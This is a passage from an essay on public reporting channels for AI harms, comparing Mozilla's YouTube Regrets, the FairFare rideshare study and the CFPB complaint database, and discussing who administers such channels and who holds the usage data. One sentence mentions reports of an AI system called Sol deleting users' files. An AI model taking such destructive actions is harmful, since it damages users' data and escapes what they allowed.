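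Advance commitments reduce this risk. If a developer promises to publish the number of reports on each subject every month and to explain what it did about the largest group, outsiders can see when it breaks the promise. Without a reporting channel, critics would also have only scattered anecdotes and be easier to dismiss. But these benefits depend on publication, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a developer running its own mechanism could avoid accountability by keeping the findings to itself.

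Minorities have a different reason to be wary of a channel for "the public", because their complaints can be outnumbered. Suppose 950 people complain that an assistant is too chatty, and 50 blind users complain that its new layout doesn't work with their screen readers. A developer that starts with the largest group of complaints will fix the chattiness first. Dai and colleagues mention "counterpublics", a term from political theory for marginalised groups that build knowledge and act together, but leave open whether AIR mechanisms would help them.

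An administrator can partly protect small groups by ranking complaints by severity, or by testing whether a group sends more than its share of reports, although that test is slower for small groups. A group can also run its own mechanism. The rideshare drivers in Calacci and colleagues' study did so through their union, and a union organiser suggested what to measure.

### Choosing an administrator

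An administrator that doesn't own the system has less reason to hide bad results, but it also knows less and can do less about them.

| | Developer (first party) | Organisation using the system (second party) | Outsider (third party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to transcripts and usage figures | Full | Its own use, if the software gives it the records | Only what people send in or the law makes available |
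| Power to fix the system | Can change or withdraw it | Can restrict its use, press the vendor or switch to another | None directly, though a regulator may have legal powers |
| Freedom to publish | Full, but bad results may hurt its business | May depend on its contract with the vendor | Usually wide |
| Funding | Secure while the company values the work | Competes with the organisation's other needs | Grants that end, or public money that depends on politics |

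Dai and colleagues also warn that a developer may unintentionally define the system too narrowly. For example, a company that collects reports only on its model's answers would miss a fault in the app's memory feature. A hospital is less likely to make that mistake, since its doctors use the whole product. It also knows how many consultations they held, so unlike an outside charity it can calculate a reporting rate, though it learns nothing about other hospitals.

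The outsiders' main weakness is funding. Foundations pay for many independent audits, and Dai and colleagues report that many of the groups running them cease to exist. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped drivers find discrepancies in their pay, no longer exists. The rideshare project FairFare grew out of an earlier one, DriversSeat, and Dai and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had ever used DriversSeat's data. When a reporting mechanism closes, the people running its successor may have no old reports to compare with the new ones, so they can't tell whether a fault is recent.

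In aviation, the FAA funds the reporting system and NASA runs it. A law could similarly make AI developers pay for an office that they do not control. The payment would have to be compulsory, because an office that depends on voluntary contributions has a reason not to upset its largest contributor.

### Who holds the usage figures

Suppose a charity verifies 500 reports that an AI assistant gave wrong doses for children in one month. The developer replies that the assistant had two billion conversations that month, so the reports concern only one in four million. But if four million of those conversations were about children's medicine, the reports concern one in 8,000 of them.

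The first figure is accurate but makes the problem look negligible. If the developer publishes it and withholds the number of conversations about children's medicine, the charity can't calculate the second figure. The developer can also call the charity's estimate exaggerated without releasing the data that would settle the matter. This effectively lets the developer decide which outside findings anyone can check. For instance, when OpenAI described Sol's file deletions as extremely rare, outsiders had no count of the risky sessions to compare with the reports.

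Rideshare companies have a similar advantage. According to Calacci and colleagues, the companies often dismiss drivers' screenshots as unrepresentative, although only they have the complete data. A bill to make the industry more transparent failed in Colorado in 2023. Some union organisers blamed the companies' lobbyists, who seemed more authoritative to legislators because they could cite internal figures.

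The right to see one's own data only partly solves this. In Europe, a driver can demand a copy of everything a platform holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a London group, tried to combine these copies, but platforms did not comply with its requests and the drivers had little legal recourse. Even if the platforms had complied, the data would have covered only the drivers who took part. Similarly, a chatbot user can share their own conversation but cannot say how many conversations there were on the same subject.

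A developer could publish totals without revealing anyone's conversation. Monthly counts by subject and language, with the smallest groups left out, would be enough for the charity to calculate a rate. But the choice of categories would limit what others could check. New York and Chicago require rideshare companies to disclose some data, but Calacci and colleagues note that it omits the demographics of drivers and riders, so nobody can use it to check whether pay differs between groups.

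Independent evaluators could examine the figures in confidence, but only if their agreements cover them. For example, Apollo Research and Transluce's planned work under their November 2026 agreements with OpenAI concerns model behaviour and gaps in the company's tests. An evaluator who can test a model but can't see the complaints about it or how many people use it is no better able than the charity to say how often users get a wrong dose.

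### Regretted videos on YouTube

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had no access to YouTube's records when it asked volunteers to report videos they regretted watching. Its *YouTube Regrets* states that 37,380 people installed the RegretsReporter extension and 1,662 of them, fewer than one in 20, reported 3,362 videos between July 2020 and May 2021.

Mozilla and research assistants from the University of Exeter compared the reported videos with YouTube's own rules. Misinformation, especially about COVID-19, was the most common problem among the videos they thought YouTube should not host or should not recommend. This check made the findings harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, although YouTube might have interpreted its rules differently.

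According to DataEthics' *YouTube Regrets*, YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos that volunteers regretted. Whether recommendations are worse than other ways of finding videos depends on how much of the volunteers' viewing came from them. If that share was also 71%, the volunteers regretted recommended videos no more often than others, but if it was half, they regretted them about two and a half times as often. Dai and colleagues report that the study did find recommendations disproportionately responsible. However, the finding covers only volunteers, and only YouTube could check it against all its viewers.

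YouTube responded publicly to the study but never said it had changed its recommendations as a result. It may have made changes quietly, or for other reasons. Mozilla recommended that platforms let researchers audit their recommendation systems, which would have allowed outsiders to check whether YouTube had made changes.

### Rideshare pay in Colorado

There is a stronger case that FairFare changed something. Calacci and colleagues designed it in 2023 with a Colorado union that wanted to know how much of each fare Uber kept. They first planned to have passengers scan a code in the car and enter the price they had paid. Drivers pointed out that one annoyed passenger could get them removed from the platform, so the researchers instead used Argyle, a service that retrieves a driver's records with the driver's permission, including the price the passenger paid. Lyft's records did not show that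 price, so the study covers only Uber.

The union recruited 45 drivers, whose accounts provided data on 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. For each ride, the researchers calculated

take rate = Uber's fees / (price paid by the passenger − tip)

The average take rate was 30%. This is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers removed rides on which Uber lost money, for example after giving the passenger a discount. The 45 drivers were also volunteers from one union, so the average may not hold for all Colorado drivers.

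In a survey, the drivers guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares, and they thought 21% would be fair. Uber actually kept 33%. The data therefore supported their complaint that Uber took more than they considered fair, but showed that they had greatly overestimated its share. A union that published the 33% figure would have had a credible number, but a less dramatic one than its members expected.

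Colorado's governor signed a transparency law on June 5, 2024. CITP, a Princeton research centre that helped develop FairFare, explains in *Revolutionizing Rideshare* that the law took effect on February 1, 2025, and requires companies such as Uber and Lyft to disclose what the driver earns and how much of the fare the company keeps. CITP's *Building on Colorado's Success* adds that companies must give data to the state twice a year. The law does not limit the company's share of the fare or set a minimum wage.

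There is only modest evidence for Dai and colleagues' claim that FairFare's statistics led to "direct legislative impact". Calacci and colleagues interviewed two union officials, who said the data had prepared them for negotiations and influenced the bill's wording. The researchers could not trace any phrase in the law to their data. They also warn that the officials, who hoped to keep working with them, may have been reluctant to criticise the project. One of the researchers was a part-time organiser for the same union.

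FairFare also complicates the claim that reports are persuasive because they are combined. Calacci and colleagues found that averages were often less effective in advocacy than extreme examples, and the officials especially valued rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more. Pooling data still helped the drivers, because the union found those rides by collecting data on thousands of rides, and the average showed that they weren't typical.

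Uber's response shows that a successful campaign can also hurt the people who took part. FindLaw reports that Uber told Colorado drivers its app would no longer accept tips, and blamed the state's new laws. The company also withdrew benefits such as priority support. In FairFare's data, tips averaged $2.82 a ride, about 17% of drivers' combined base pay and tips. Some drivers put codes on their back seats so that passengers could tip them directly, but it is unclear how much this recovered.

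The union had some advantages that Mozilla lacked. It was already working on a bill and knew which figure would help, and the state could compel Uber to disclose that figure. Mozilla mostly had to persuade a company that was free to ignore it.

### Millions of complaints about banks and credit reports

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a regulator, runs a complaint database with far more reports than either project has. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in those complaints, but the bureau's account suggests that the complaints have had more influence than this implies.

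CFPB's *The Bureau's Enforcement Work* lists consumer complaints, whistleblowers' tips and referrals from other regulators among the sources that may lead the agency to open an investigation. CFPB's *Your voices help drive our work* gives examples of complaints "shaping our actions", including an inquiry into bank fees and a joint letter with the agency that runs Medicare. The letter confirms that a nursing home may not make a caregiver guarantee a resident's bills as a condition of admission. CFPB's *Four million complaints* links complaints about credit reports to a process to write new rules for the industry.

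Chris D'Angelo, a former senior official at the bureau, said that complaints "factored heavily into the enforcement actions that we brought", according to *How FTC CFPB Use Consumer Complaint Data*, a blog post by the company PerformLine. The bureau and its former officials have reason to emphasise the value of complaints, but his statement is specific enough to cast doubt on the idea that complaints led to no enforcement.

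Named cases that began with a pattern in the database are harder to find. Most complaints are about credit reporting, so that is the obvious place to look. CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* describes an order that fined Equifax $15 million, partly for handling consumers' disputes badly. The CFPB sued Experian over similar failings in January 2025, but its announcement does not say that complaints prompted the suit. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Complaint Process Database* (2025) mentions a whistleblower's complaint that led to an investigation of Wells Fargo, but the CFPB would count such a tip separately from the public's complaints.

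Dai and colleagues are therefore right that the database has no well-documented success comparable to the discovery, through the vaccine system, that RotaShield was dangerous. But complaints probably did contribute to enforcement, although other evidence did too, which makes it hard to determine how much the complaints mattered.

Journalists can also use complaints to the bureau to find a company that few people have heard of. ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* describes how complaints led two reporters to a Wisconsin tribe's lending business, which charged annual interest of about 600%. A few months after the story appeared, the tribe settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general. It denied the allegations but agreed to stop lending to Minnesotans and to forgive their outstanding loans. The timing does not prove that the story led to the settlement.

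### How the same database lost much of its use

The reporters could read borrowers' own descriptions because the CFPB published them when the borrowers agreed. On August 14, 2026, the bureau announced that it would stop publishing them. National Law Review's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) lists some of the bureau's reasons, including that the accounts are unverified, come from a "less-than-representative sample" and can unfairly damage a company's reputation.

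Most of these weaknesses apply equally to the complaint counts that the bureau still publishes. The written accounts are often more useful than the counts for finding an unfamiliar problem. A hundred complaints in the category "checking account" might concern a hundred different things, but the accounts could show that the same software update had locked all the customers out. Mondaq's *Consumer Complaint Narratives, Controversial From The Start* (2026) argues instead that only a fraction of such accounts are useful and that trained staff who sort complaints into categories do more good. Sorting works well when the right category already exists.

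The bureau also had a serious problem with the number of complaints. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that complaints rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, when 88% concerned credit reporting. In June 2026 the CFPB attributed the growth in credit-reporting complaints partly to firms that promise to repair people's credit, social media influencers, and AI tools that act for consumers. It said that without reforms it could not rely on the data to reflect consumers' experiences.

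Companies can affect the public record too. A company that suspects a complaint is fraudulent can return it to the bureau, and the complaint then stays out of the public database. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints for this reason in 2025, and one credit-reporting company returned more than 90% of them. That company may have received far more fraudulent complaints than its rivals, or it may have been quicker to suspect fraud. Someone who sees only the published complaints can't tell which, and may conclude that the company has fewer dissatisfied customers than it does.

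Many people who complain still get results. In 2025, companies reported giving relief in about 37% of the complaints sent to them, almost always non-monetary, such as a corrected credit report. But the bureau now does much less to force companies to change the practices behind the complaints. *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), a tally by the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, lists 47 enforcement cases that the bureau's current leadership has dismissed or terminated, and only one that it has started.

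The CFPB thus did less with complaints as it received more of them, although the public still had the right to complain and the bureau still had its legal powers. A government office with a secure flow of reports and the authority to act on them can still stop acting when its leadership changes. A charity with its own copy of the reports could at least continue to analyse them and publish its findings.

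Outsiders can see even less about complaints involving chatbots. An American who gets a harmful answer can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which oversees consumer protection in most industries. The FTC's complaint database, Consumer Sentinel, has online tools for exploring the data, but it does not publish people's written accounts, as Mondaq notes. A researcher who saw complaints rise could not read what the chatbot had told people or tell whether 50 of them had met the same fault.
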